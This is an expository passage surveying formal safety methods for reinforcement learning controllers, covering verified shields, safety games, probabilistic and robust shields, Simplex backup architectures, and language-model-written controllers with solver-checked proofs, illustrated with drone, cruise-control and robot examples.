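Polynomial invariants of higher degree can enclose more of the safe states, so the shield intervenes less, but they take longer to find and evaluate. For the pendulum, however, the solver found no invariant of degree 2 within two hours but found one of degree 4 in 23 seconds. For a self-driving benchmark, raising the degree from 4 to 8 reduced interventions by 4 per cent and increased the extra running time from 7 to 27 per cent.

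A shield is also faster to replace than a network. When the team lengthened the cart-pole's pole by 15 centimetres, they produced a new shield in four minutes, while networks of the size they used took at least 25 minutes to train.

The proof and the shield's predictions both depend on equations that treat motion as a series of straight-line steps, each lasting 0.01 seconds. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation can be poor when a system is strongly nonlinear.

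### Staying safe during training

A shield built after training does nothing about the accidents that happen while the network is still learning. This matters if a robot learns in the real world. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, therefore keep a verified shield in place from the first step. An engineer has to supply the first safe program by hand, and their method, REVEL, then repeats three operations:

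1. **Lift.** Train a network to imitate the current program, so that learning starts from its behaviour.
2. **Update.** Improve the network by reinforcement learning while the program and its invariant shield it.
3. **Project.** Find a new program that imitates the improved, shielded network and that a verifier can prove safe.

The third operation is the difficult one. The program is a set of linear formulas, each for its own region of states. REVEL splits a region in two and fits a formula to the network in each half, restricting the weights to a range in which the verifier has proved every choice safe. It keeps the split if the new program is closer to the network than the old one. No step requires a proof about the network, an advantage because the best network verifiers of the time could not verify any of the benchmark networks within half an hour.

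Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten tasks against DDPG, an ordinary learning algorithm, and CPO, which limits only average cost. DDPG and CPO each violated the safety requirement during training on eight of the ten tasks. On a cruise-control task, where a car follows another as closely as it can, CPO averaged 673 violations per training run. REVEL had none because its design rules them out, and it performed about as well as DDPG or better on seven of the ten tasks.

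Updating the shield also helped performance. On four tasks, REVEL beat a version that kept the original shield, by a wide margin on two. In cruise control, the car with the fixed shield braked first and kept the largest gap, while REVEL's car could come closer and brake later without crashing. This result fits a bound in the paper. The more often the shield acts, the weaker the guarantee on how good the final program will be, because the network learns nothing useful from actions it did not choose.

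But shield synthesis took an average of 87 per cent of the training time on eight of the ten tasks. In one navigation task, the network updates took 16 minutes and the shield updates about seven hours. Anderson and colleagues also had to build a worst-case model of each task by hand, with straight-line upper and lower limits in place of curves. Each safety property covered only a limited time. They warn that users who specify the environment or the property badly may believe that their system is safe when it isn't.

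### Choosing among actions that a prover has justified

An engineer can also prove a whole range of behaviour safe in advance, and let the learner choose freely within it. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, call this justified speculative control. Their proofs use differential dynamic logic, a language for systems in which a computer makes decisions and physical motion continues in between. Its programs contain assignments, tests, choices, loops and differential equations. If α is such a program, the formula [α]P means that P is true after every possible run of α. A typical safety claim has the form

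start → [(control; motion)*] safe

where the star means "repeat any number of times". The claim is that every run from a permitted start ends in a safe state, however often the loop repeats.

The logic requires every assumption to be explicit. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) gives the example of a ball dropped from height H, which should never bounce higher than H. The formula is false until it includes assumptions such as a starting speed of zero, because a ball thrown upwards could rise above H. Contradictory starting conditions are more dangerous, because they make the formula true of any controller, including a faulty one.

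For cruise control, Fulton and Platzer wrote a controller that always lets the car brake but lets it accelerate only when there is enough room. The proof covers every permitted choice, so a learning algorithm can look for the most efficient one without a new proof. The prover, KeYmaera X, also generates two checks to run while the car drives. One tests whether the proved controller permits an action, and the other tests whether the car's last movement matched the equations used in the proof. As long as the movement matches, the learner chooses only among permitted actions. After a mismatch, the proof no longer applies, and the learner may try any action.

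If the equations are accurate, the system provably stays safe throughout learning. In simulation, after 100,000 training steps, the learned controller did not crash from any of 12,848 starting states, while a controller trained by the same algorithm without the restriction crashed from 10,492 of them. However, the safe controller lost track of the car in front from 12,375 starting states. It followed the car properly from only 473, or under 4 per cent, which gives it little practical use as a cruise control. The unrestricted controller did so from 72.

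A further experiment broke the main assumption by moving the cars closer together at random in 5 per cent of steps. After the same amount of training, the restricted controller crashed from 5 starting states and the unrestricted one from 10,561. The theorem doesn't cover these runs, so the evidence is only experimental, but it suggests that the restriction still helps when the model is slightly wrong.

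### Programs written by language models

Since 2025, several groups have replaced the sketch and the neural teacher with a language model that writes the program directly. In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this approach to match a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on two control tasks. They report readable logic and a traceable design process as benefits, but not safety proofs.

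*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) did add proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote Python controllers for a simulated steel mill, which rolls a hot slab to a target thickness in several passes, and revised each program based on how it performed. The best program scored 55.5, against 41.0 for a simple handwritten controller.

The solver Z3 proved three properties for all 174 audited programs. A program never commands a pass that makes the slab thinner than its target, a reduction above the limit for one pass, or a negative reduction. The whole audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per program. Like the TORCS proofs, these proofs cover single commands, and they don't use a model of the mill. The best program still exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times in 81 test cases, compared with 4 times for the handwritten program.

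The best program also got stuck on 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs. In one, it had to roll a slab down to 2 millimetres and reached 5.400015. The next pass could remove at most 3.4 millimetres, slightly less than the 3.400015 that remained, so the program skipped its finishing rule and requested a 0.5-millimetre reduction. The simulator ignores any reduction below 1 millimetre, so nothing changed and the program repeated the request until time ran out. The program violated no safety property, but Siboni and colleagues point out that a one-line requirement to keep making progress would have caught the fault.

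The team also found two bugs in its audit tool. One made 22 programs appear to break rules that they obeyed. The other produced false proofs, for 63 programs, that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction. The best program was among the 63, and it violates that property. The team fixed both bugs before publishing the results, but a less careful team might have relied on the false proofs.

The language model can also write the invariant. In *BarrierBench* (2025), a model proposes a barrier certificate, sometimes with a controller, and a solver checks it. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) sends whatever the solvers cannot settle to Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step of a mathematical proof. A language model writes the Lean proof but cannot change the statement to be proved, so its mistakes can waste time but not produce a false guarantee. *LLM2Cert* verified 81 of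 105 problems, about 17 percentage points more than when the model had a single attempt without feedback.

In one problem, a system with two variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc centred on the point (2, 2). The model proposed a formula for each of the two control inputs, and the circle of radius 1 around the origin as the barrier. Solvers quickly confirmed that the inputs stay within their limits, that every starting point lies inside the circle, and that the disc lies outside it. The last condition, that the motion on the circle always points inwards, contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver timed out. The model's third attempt to prove this condition in Lean succeeded.

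This proof holds for the exact equations, whereas Zhu and colleagues had to replace such terms with polynomials. But the controllers in *LLM2Cert* only have to satisfy the safety or stability conditions, not maximise a reward, so these results do not show whether a language model can write a controller that is both provably safe and as good as a trained network.

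## What does a shield guarantee?

Zhu and colleagues' shield can block harmless actions because it relies on one program's invariant. Most shields for reinforcement learning instead account for every action the agent could take in each state, which yields the largest set of states from which the agent can stay safe.

### Working backwards from a crash

An engineer first writes down the safety property and builds a model of the environment that keeps only the features relevant to it. Some properties also require a memory of earlier steps. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trained agents on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers, with the rule that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A single frame does not show how long the diver has been on board. The standard solution is to extend the state with an automaton, a small machine that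 tracks progress towards a violation. The automaton for this rule has 31 states. Breaking the rule then means entering a specific bad state, so the same construction works for deadlines and collisions.

For an absolute guarantee, the environment then becomes an opponent. In each round the agent picks an action, and the opponent then picks the worst outcome that the model allows. Computer scientists call this a safety game, and the agent wins by never entering a bad state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the algorithm that solves it:

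1. Mark every bad state.
2. Mark every state in which, whatever the agent does, the opponent can force a move into a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass marks nothing new.

The running time grows linearly with the size of the model. The states marked in step 2 are dangerous because the agent can no longer rule out a violation, even though none has occurred yet. The states that remain unmarked form the winning region.

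Suppose a drone flies towards a building and cannot stop or turn. It moves one cell forward at each step, at a height between 1 and 5. The agent can keep the drone at its current height or make it climb two cells (but never above 5), and then a gust may push it down one cell (but never below 1). The building is three cells high, so the drone must arrive at height 4 or 5.

The first pass marks heights 1 and 2 at one step before the building. From height 2, the drone climbs to 4, but a gust brings it down to 3 and it crashes. From height 1, it crashes even without a gust. Height 3 stays unmarked because the drone climbs to 5 and a gust still leaves it at 4. The second pass marks height 1 at two steps before the building, since a gust during the climb would leave the drone at height 2 with one step to go. The third pass marks nothing because the drone can recover from any height at three steps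 before the building.

The shield allows an action only if every possible outcome lies in the winning region:

| Height | Three steps before | Two steps before | One step before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | climb or hold | climb or hold | climb or hold |
| 4 | climb or hold | climb or hold | climb |
| 3 | climb or hold | climb | climb |
| 2 | climb | climb | dangerous |
| 1 | climb | dangerous | dangerous |

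Every state in the winning region has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action leads back into the winning region. So a drone that starts there never hits the building, whatever the learned policy proposes. The shield blocks an action only if the opponent could then force a crash, so it never interferes with a policy that is already safe against the worst case.

This guarantee requires the shield to know which state the system is in. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a library in which the user generally has to write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. If that function is wrong, or if a vision system mistakes a building for open sky, the shield looks up the wrong row of the table, and the proof does not reveal the error. The engineer also has to decide what happens if the system ends up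 outside the winning region. Common choices are a fixed action, such as braking or landing, and the least risky action available.

### Offering safe actions or overriding unsafe ones

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe.

With a pre-shield, the learning algorithm makes the final choice, so it always receives the reward for the action it picked. The algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions as input, and versions of several common methods do. A post-shield works with any algorithm, so it is easier to add, but it can distort learning. Suppose a car's agent proposes to accelerate, the shield brakes instead, and the agent is rewarded for staying on the road. If the algorithm credits that reward to accelerating, it wrongly learns that accelerating was a good choice. The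 review of shields recommends crediting the action the shield carried out.

That correction may not be enough. If the algorithm records no penalty for the rejected action, the agent may keep proposing it because its estimated reward is still high. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also record the rejected action as worth zero, the lowest possible value in their setting because they assume rewards are never negative.

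The choice of replacement action also matters. A post-shield can apply a fixed action, such as braking, or choose the safe action that the agent rates highest. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a shield that steps in only at the last moment can leave a robot oscillating at the edge of the safe region or permanently stuck there. Their shield checks whether the agent's policy will stay safe for the next several steps. If it won't, the shield simulates many moves from nearby states, correcting unsafe moves, and uses the results to update a temporary copy of the agent's action values. The agent then uses the updated values to choose an action, which must still pass the ordinary safety check, so a poor simulation can reduce reward but cannot cause a violation. In grid worlds, Jin and colleagues found that even a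 short lookahead can find the best path.

Whether a shield speeds up learning depends on the task. It keeps the agent from spending episodes on crashes, which helps most when rewards are rare. But the agent can also learn from crashes, and a restrictive shield may keep it away from states it needs to explore to find the best policy. If the shield's rules stay fixed, algorithms that would converge without it still converge, because the shield and the environment together behave like another Markov decision process.

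The review demonstrates the favourable case with a drone that must deliver a package in a grid world while avoiding buildings and a second drone. The shield's model assumes that the second drone is trying to cause a collision. Over five training runs, the shielded agent never collided and learned to deliver the package in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but only after many crashes. In a comparable test by Pranger and Könighofer, in which an adversary patrols the grid, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary.

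The absence of collisions in these tests is unsurprising, because the simulator uses the same rules as the shield's model. The faster learning is more informative, because no theorem predicts it.

### Allowing a little risk

The shield for the gust example forbids the drone from staying at height 2 when it is three steps before the building. A crash would require three gusts in a row. If each gust has a probability of 5 per cent, forbidding this action seems excessive.

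A probabilistic shield calculates the risk of each action and blocks those above a limit. The risk is the probability of reaching a bad state within the horizon if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. The calculation again works backwards. One step before the building, at height 2, climbing has a risk of 0.05. Two steps before, at height 1, a gust during the climb leaves the drone at height 2, so climbing has a risk of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Three steps before, at height 2, a gust while the drone holds its height leaves it at height 1, so holding has a risk of 0.05 × 0.0025, or 1 in 8,000. A shield with a limit of 1 per cent would allow it.

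The review tested this kind of shield on another delivery drone. In each cell, the wind had a 5 per cent chance of displacing the drone in a direction specific to that cell. The horizon was 20 steps, and the shields had risk limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Without a shield, the agent learned the shortest route, which ran through a narrow gap between buildings and had a relatively high risk of a crash. The shields with limits of 0.03 and 0.05 still let the drone through the gap but kept it slightly further from the walls. The zero-risk shield forced a long detour around the buildings, which lowered the reward. Agents with stricter limits crashed less during training. More surprisingly, the agents with limits of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than either the unshielded agent or the zero-risk agent.

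However, these limits apply to each decision and do not cap the risk of the whole flight. Suppose an agent has a harmless action and a risky action with a 0.1 chance of harm, and its total risk over four steps must not exceed 0.1. It can then take the risky action at most once. At the first step, the shield calculates that taking the risky action and only harmless ones afterwards gives a total risk of 0.1, so it allows the risky action. If no harm occurs, the shield repeats the calculation from the new state, gets the same answer, and allows the risky action again. Taking the risky action twice carries a total risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. An agent that takes it at all four steps has a 34 per cent chance of harm, even though the shield allowed it each time.

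The review discusses this weakness and two alternatives. A shield could keep a record of past risks and block the risky action after its first use. Such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they restrict the agent because of dangers it has already survived. The shield could instead ban the risky action entirely. That would work here, but in many environments every action carries some risk, so the agent would have no actions left.

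Pranger and Könighofer also apply their limit to each action. They write that their shield provably enforces this limit, but for any limit above zero, this holds only for single actions. Their agents, trained next to a lava field with limits of 0.01 and 0.001, still fell in a few times.

A shield that judges actions one by one can let the total risk far exceed the limit. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, tested such a shield on a power-management task, where the agent should serve as many requests as possible before a battery runs out. The total risk was supposed to stay below 1 per cent. For an agent trained only for reward, the shield allowed every action, and the probability of failure was 47.9 per cent, the same as without a shield.

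### Why no shield can do both jobs

An absolute shield prevents every violation and never interferes with a policy that is already safe, which makes it both safe and maximally permissive. Heck and colleagues use a five-state counterexample to prove that for any probability limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can be both.

In concrete terms, imagine that a coin toss sends a robot into a left or a right corridor. Each corridor has a safe exit and an exit where the robot is certain to crash. The probability of a crash must not exceed 0.5. Consider three policies:

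- **Left only:** take the crash exit on the left and the safe exit on the right. The risk is 0.5, so this policy is within the limit.
- **Right only:** take the safe exit on the left and the crash exit on the right. This policy is also within the limit.
- **Both:** take the crash exit in either corridor. The robot is certain to crash.

Now suppose the robot is in the left corridor and heads for the crash exit. Blocking it would interfere with "left only", which is a safe policy, so a fully permissive shield must let the robot crash. It must also let the robot crash in the right corridor, or it would interfere with "right only". But a shield that allows the crash exit in both corridors also allows "both", which breaks the limit.

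A policy's risk depends on what it would do on every branch, but the shield observes only the branch that occurs. When the robot is in the left corridor, the shield has no information about whether the robot would have behaved well in the right one. An absolute shield doesn't need that information, because a single branch that leads to a violation makes a policy unsafe.

### Shields that keep a total limit

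Heck and colleagues then construct shields with weaker guarantees, which differ in what they assume about the unseen branches. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on those branches. It adds up the extra risk the agent takes during the actual run and intervenes once the total exceeds the limit. It never blocks a safe policy, but it would allow the crash exit in both corridors. A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on the unseen branches and allows risky actions only after the agent has taken enough safe ones to offset this assumed risk. It always enforces the limit, but it would block both crash exits. In the experiments, it allowed no more than an absolute shield did.

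A better compromise is a saturated shield, which enforces the limit but would fail to if it allowed even one more policy. One such shield for the corridors allows the crash exit on the left and blocks it on the right, and another does the reverse. Saturated shields always exist, but nobody has an algorithm that computes one directly in the general case.

The team therefore approximates them. The procedure starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of the agent's past decisions and permits each one, together with the history that led to it, if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. The order of the log affects what the agent may do. If the left crash exit comes first, the shield permits it and then refuses the right one.

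The same procedure can run while the agent is operating. The shield blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, and may permit it from the next episode on. The rules should not change during an episode, because the shield would then permit a crash both in a run that went left and in a run that went right, and the policy as a whole would be certain to crash.

The table shows the results for a delivery drone trained only for reward, with a total risk limit of 20 per cent:

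| Shield | Actions allowed | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 24.0% |
| Absolute | 20.7% | 0% |
| Judges each action separately | 100% | 24.0% |
| Built from a log | 65.6% | 20.0% |
| Built during operation | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Built from a log, ignores history | 23.9% | 5.4% |

The shields built from experience kept to the limit and allowed the drone two or three times as many of its actions as the absolute shield. The last row shows that history matters a lot for the drone, but on the power-management task a shield without memory did as well or better.

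The gains were much smaller under strict limits. With a limit of 1 per cent, the shield built from a log allowed 21.8 per cent of the drone's actions, barely more than the absolute shield. On a larger drone model with a 20 per cent limit, the shield that checks each action separately happened to stay within the limit, at 13.9 per cent, and allowed more actions than the shield built from a log. But a user could not have relied on that, because the same kind of shield failed on the smaller model. The new shields also used up to 432 megabytes of memory, compared with about 10 at most for an absolute shield, though they could check at least 700 decisions per second.

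Another approach requires the agent to reveal more about its plans. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) give the agent a violation budget equal to the risk limit. With each action, the agent must declare how it divides the budget among the possible next states, and the expected budget after the step may not exceed the current one. At the coin toss, the agent could assign a budget of 1 to the left corridor and 0 to the right, for an average of 0.5. It may then crash on the left but not on the right. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, every policy the shield allows is safe and every safe policy remains available. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because that theorem covers shields that see only the agent's choices along the way, while here the agent commits in advance on all branches, including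 those that do not occur.

Goodall and Belardinelli use a simpler rule. They divide the total limit into limits for each step that add up to no more than the total. They prove that the total risk stays within the limit if the fallback policy starts within it. Equal shares can be very restrictive. In the earlier example, a total limit of 0.1 over four steps leaves 0.025 per step, so the agent could never use the risky action, although one use would be acceptable. A less restrictive version subtracts only the immediate risk of each action and carries the rest forward, which would permit one use.

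Letting the agent divide the risk budget should in theory produce better policies, but it also gives the agent more to learn. Goodall and Belardinelli compared their rule with ProbShield, an earlier method in which the agent divides its risk among the next states. They used four small tasks where both methods were given the true probabilities. Their simpler rule achieved higher reward on all four, including 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world with coloured bombs. Both methods met their safety limits to within sampling error.

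### When nobody knows the probabilities

All these results assume that the shield has the correct probabilities, which an engineer rarely knows but can estimate from data. For example, the shield could use 5 per cent if the wind displaced the drone in 50 of 1,000 trials. If the true figure is higher, a proof based on that estimate understates the risk. In experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, shields built on such estimates often missed the required level of safety when the number of samples was small or moderate.

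Their robust shield uses a range instead. For 50 displacements in 1,000 trials, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3.7 to 6.5 per cent. In practice, each interval must be wider than that, because the intervals for all transitions have to be correct at the same time. The shield assumes that an adversary picks the worst value within the range at every step. The guarantee is that, with 95 per cent confidence, the true probabilities lie within the ranges, and if they do, the risk stays within the limit.

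The robust shield replaces the known model with the assumption that the ranges contain the true probabilities, and sampling alone cannot justify that assumption. If the drone never drifted east in 1,000 trials, an eastward drift might still be possible but rare. The method therefore needs either a list of possible transitions or a minimum probability for any transition that can occur. It also needs a simulator that can sample every action in every state. The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each pair of state and action. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. As the number of samples grew, the reward approached that of a shield that used the true probabilities.

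RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli's method, trains two policies, one to earn reward and one to stay as safe as possible. The safe policy takes over when a proposed action exceeds the step's risk limit. Such backup controllers have a longer history in aircraft and robotics. In its exact mode, RECREG uses the true probabilities, and the guarantee holds from the first step of training. In its model-based mode, it estimates the probabilities from experience. In its model-free mode, it learns the risk of each action directly, without a model.

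The two learning modes assume that any excessive risk would become visible within a fixed number of steps. This is reasonable for a car that has passed its stopping distance, because if it hits the obstacle at all, it will do so soon. The model-based mode also requires enough visits to every state-action pair. The required number scales with the number of states times the square of the ratio of the horizon to the permitted error. For 1,000 states, a horizon of 20 and an error of 0.01, that is four billion visits per pair, not counting a logarithmic factor and an unspecified constant. The model-free mode's guarantee holds only once its estimates have converged.

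These conditions mean that neither learning mode can guarantee safety early in training, when the agent is still collecting the data. In the experiments, however, both modes reached the required safety level on almost all the small tasks, falling short mainly on those with more states. The version for Seaquest uses neural networks to predict what will happen, and its guarantee applies only if those predictions are accurate enough.

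*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) does not model the environment. It trains a critic, a network that estimates the lowest total cost the agent can still achieve after each action. The agent has a cost budget, and when its intended mix of actions would exceed that budget, the shield mixes in the safest known action until the expected cost is within it. The agent can therefore sometimes take an action that an absolute shield would always forbid.

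The guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy instead of a known model. If Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions, and γ is the discount factor for costs, the expected cost can exceed the budget by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that is 200 times the error. An error of 0.05 would allow an excess of 10, which equals the whole cost limit in four of the six test tasks. The largest error is also hard to know, because the critic may be wrong in states that the agent has rarely visited.

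In simulation, ProSh did better than this bound might suggest. It stayed below its cost limit throughout training on two tasks with a speed limit, and after a few steps on two others. On two tasks that required driving to a goal around hazards, it came close to the limit or slightly exceeded it, and earned less reward than some less safe methods. Each result comes from only three training runs. Even with a perfect critic, the method would bound only the expected cost, so it does not rule out the pattern Tetteh and Fleming described, in which the average cost is acceptable but a few episodes are terrible.

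### Explaining what a shield forbids

A shield is usually a lookup table with one row for each state. An engineer can trust that it matches the model but cannot easily see why it blocked a particular action. A decision tree could replace the table, but the tree would be large because each state may allow any combination of actions. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the explanation into three smaller trees.

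Suppose a car is at position 3, an object is at position 7, and the driver asks why the car may not keep its speed. The top tree sorts states into four categories: safe, where every action is allowed; critical, where only some are; dangerous, where every action is too risky; and unsafe, where a violation has already happened. It classifies the current state as critical because the object is between 3 and 10 metres away. A second tree covers the actions in that category and shows that only braking is allowed when the distance is below 5 metres. The third tree traces the consequences of the blocked action. If the car kept its speed, it would reach position 5, and from there even braking would lead to a collision within two steps.

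The largest shield in the experiments was for a three-lane highway on which the car could change its speed, and its lookup table had 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes, while the top tree had 57 and the second-level trees averaged 45. To understand one decision, a person follows one path through the top tree and one through a second-level tree. The method reduced tree size much less on a task in which an aircraft has to follow the centre line of a taxiway. In one version of that task, a single tree had 37 nodes and the top tree had 33.

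The top tree classifies every state exactly as the shield does, so it describes the component that runs, unlike a tree that only imitates a network. The trees are compact partly because users can supply helpful quantities, such as the distance to the nearest hole in a grid world. Rieder and colleagues measured only the size of the trees and have not yet tested whether people understand them. The trees explain which actions the shield permits, but not how the agent chooses among them.

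## What has been proved for robots and aircraft?

A lookup table with one row per state works well in a grid world. But a robot's position and speed vary continuously, and the obstacles around it differ between buildings, so robotics engineers can't list every state in advance. They often use a backup controller instead.

### Handing over in time

The standard design is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one controls the system. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems, and the unverified controller can also be a neural network.

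The monitor must check whether the backup could still keep the system safe after the learned controller's next action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) does this by simulation. At each step, the algorithm predicts the state that the learned action would lead to, then simulates the backup from that state for up to N steps. If the backup reaches an invariant set without passing through an unsafe state, the predicted state is "recoverable" and the algorithm takes the learned action. Otherwise, it switches to the backup immediately.

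Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second, chooses an action every 0.2 seconds, and can slow down by 1 metre per second each second. Like the cart on the dry floor, it needs 2 metres to stop, and it covers 0.4 metres per step at full speed. When the wall is 2.6 metres away, another step at full speed would leave 2.2 metres, which is enough, so the learned controller may continue. At 2.2 metres, another step would leave only 1.8, so the robot brakes and stops 20 centimetres short of the wall. A monitor that checked only the current distance would allow that step, because 2.2 metres is more than 2, and the backup could then no longer prevent a crash.

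The safety proof is by induction. When the robot is in a recoverable state, the algorithm allows the learned action if it leads to another recoverable state. Otherwise, the backup takes one step along its safe route to the invariant set, and the rest of that route remains available. Either way, the robot is in a recoverable state again. Every recoverable state is safe, so a robot that starts in one stays safe indefinitely. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) relies on the same argument.

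The induction depends on accurate predictions. Bastani assumes that the equations of motion are known and deterministic, and that the sensors locate every obstacle correctly. An engineer can relax the first assumption by planning for the worst disturbance within a known bound. If the brakes might slow the robot by only 0.9 metres per second each second, it needs 2.22 metres to stop, so it has to start braking at 2.6 metres. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random motion. The assumption about sensors is harder to relax, because a path straight through an obstacle will look safe in a simulation that leaves the obstacle out. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the Simplex idea to perception as well as control.

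Bastani builds the backup from a recovery policy that brings the robot to rest and a stabilising policy that keeps it there. Only the stabilising policy needs a proof in advance. The recovery policy can be a neural network, because the algorithm simulates it before relying on it. A poor recovery policy makes the robot slower, since the backup takes over more often, but doesn't make it unsafe.

Bastani tested the method only on a simulated cart-pole, where the cart had to move right without letting the pole lean more than 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees). Without the shield, the network was safe for 200 steps, the length used in training, but in 1,000-step runs it almost always let the pole fall, while the shielded version stayed safe. The proof for the stabilising policy used a polynomial approximation of the equations of motion, so, as Bastani acknowledges, the guarantee doesn't strictly apply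 to the exact equations.

The algorithm's main advantage over a shield computed in advance is that it checks one path from the current state instead of every state. The time per decision grows only linearly with N, and a new arrangement of obstacles requires no new proof. If the check takes too long, the algorithm can treat the state as unrecoverable and hand over control, which is always safe.

### A pendulum and a rover

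Nesti and colleagues built a Simplex system on real hardware, starting with a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to balance a pole hinged to its end. The learned controller was a small neural network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation by an evolutionary algorithm. The backup was a classical linear controller.

The monitor combines the two angles and two angular speeds into one number, which is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and at rest. In the model, the backup can recover from any state where this number is below 1. The monitor switches to the backup when the number reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when the number falls below 0.1, so that the two controllers don't alternate rapidly. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, it began to lose its balance under the network's control, the backup steadied it, and the network took over again.

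The switch worked on a physical machine, but the proof doesn't fully cover the experiment. Nesti and colleagues checked the current state instead of the predicted one, although they explain that a guarantee requires a prediction. The network's round trip could take 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available for each decision, which left little time for anything else. They argue that their safe region was much smaller than the true one, and report that the network never carried the pendulum beyond recovery in a single step. When they varied the model's physical parameters by 5 per cent, the backup didn't fail from any state they tested on the edge of the region, but they note that such sampling can't provide an absolute guarantee.

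Their second machine was a wheeled rover that drove along a corridor with obstacles, using a camera and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances). They had no equations that covered everything that might go wrong, so the monitor used a safety envelope, a set of zones around the rover based on its distance from obstacles. This is a sensible precaution, but there is no proof that the rover can always stop in time.

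*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex-style monitoring because nobody can yet verify a complete, realistic system with learned components. With such monitoring, engineers have less to verify, but they still need a reliable model of what they do verify.

### Learning the model from data

When the equations of motion are unknown, engineers can estimate them, but the resulting guarantee is weaker. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) keeps the recovery check but learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction a margin of uncertainty. The backup has to recover from every likely state, so the system is safe with high probability rather than with certainty.

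Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, verify the learned policy itself. They train a neural network to predict the next state, then measure its errors on held-out data. If they hold out 999 examples, for instance, and take the 950th smallest error as the margin, a new prediction will be within that margin of the true next state with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This holds whatever the true dynamics are and however poor the network is, although a poor network produces wide margins.

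The margins have to hold at every step of a run. Ma and colleagues calibrate them on whole runs, then use them to compute reachable sets up to a fixed horizon. It would be simpler to divide the permitted chance of error among the steps, but splitting 5 per cent over 100 steps leaves only 0.05 per cent for each, which makes the margins very wide. The benchmarks include lane following and drone control.

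The 95 per cent figure is guaranteed only if new data come from the same source as the 999 examples. If an engineer calibrates the margins on a dry floor, the guarantee does not cover a wet one.

### Robots that must not hit anything

The Turtlebot 3 is a small wheeled robot, popular in research, that measures distances with lidar and can turn left, turn right or drive forward. Earlier researchers trained neural networks to steer it and checked whether the networks would ever choose "forward" with a wall directly ahead. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues asked whether the robot would ever drive into a wall that starts K steps away. K only sets the starting distance, so the proof covers runs of any length.

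The controllers are tree ensembles trained to imitate the networks. Each action has its own group of trees. Every tree contributes a score, and the robot takes the action with the highest total. An ensemble can represent more complicated behaviour than a single tree, but it is harder to verify because many trees affect each decision.

The verifier sorts the infinitely many states into groups using a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the wall is more than one step away. For each pair of groups, it checks whether the policy could take the robot from some state in the first to some state in the second. If no chain of these moves connects a starting group to a collision, the policy is safe. If a chain exists, it may be a false alarm that combines moves that could not all occur in a single run. In that case, the verifier adds a condition that rules out the chain and checks again.

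For the network that had passed the earlier check, verification took no longer when the wall started further away, presumably because a robot that always turns when the wall is one step ahead will never hit it, wherever it started. The second network had failed the earlier check, yet the trees that imitated it were safe because they turned at the last step. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training encouraged it. By contrast, VIPER's toy Pong tree had a fault that its teacher didn't.

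The model over-approximates how the lidar readings can change, so the proof also holds for the exact equations. But the proof doesn't cover a glass door that the lidar fails to detect. Jain and colleagues did not test the trees on a physical robot.

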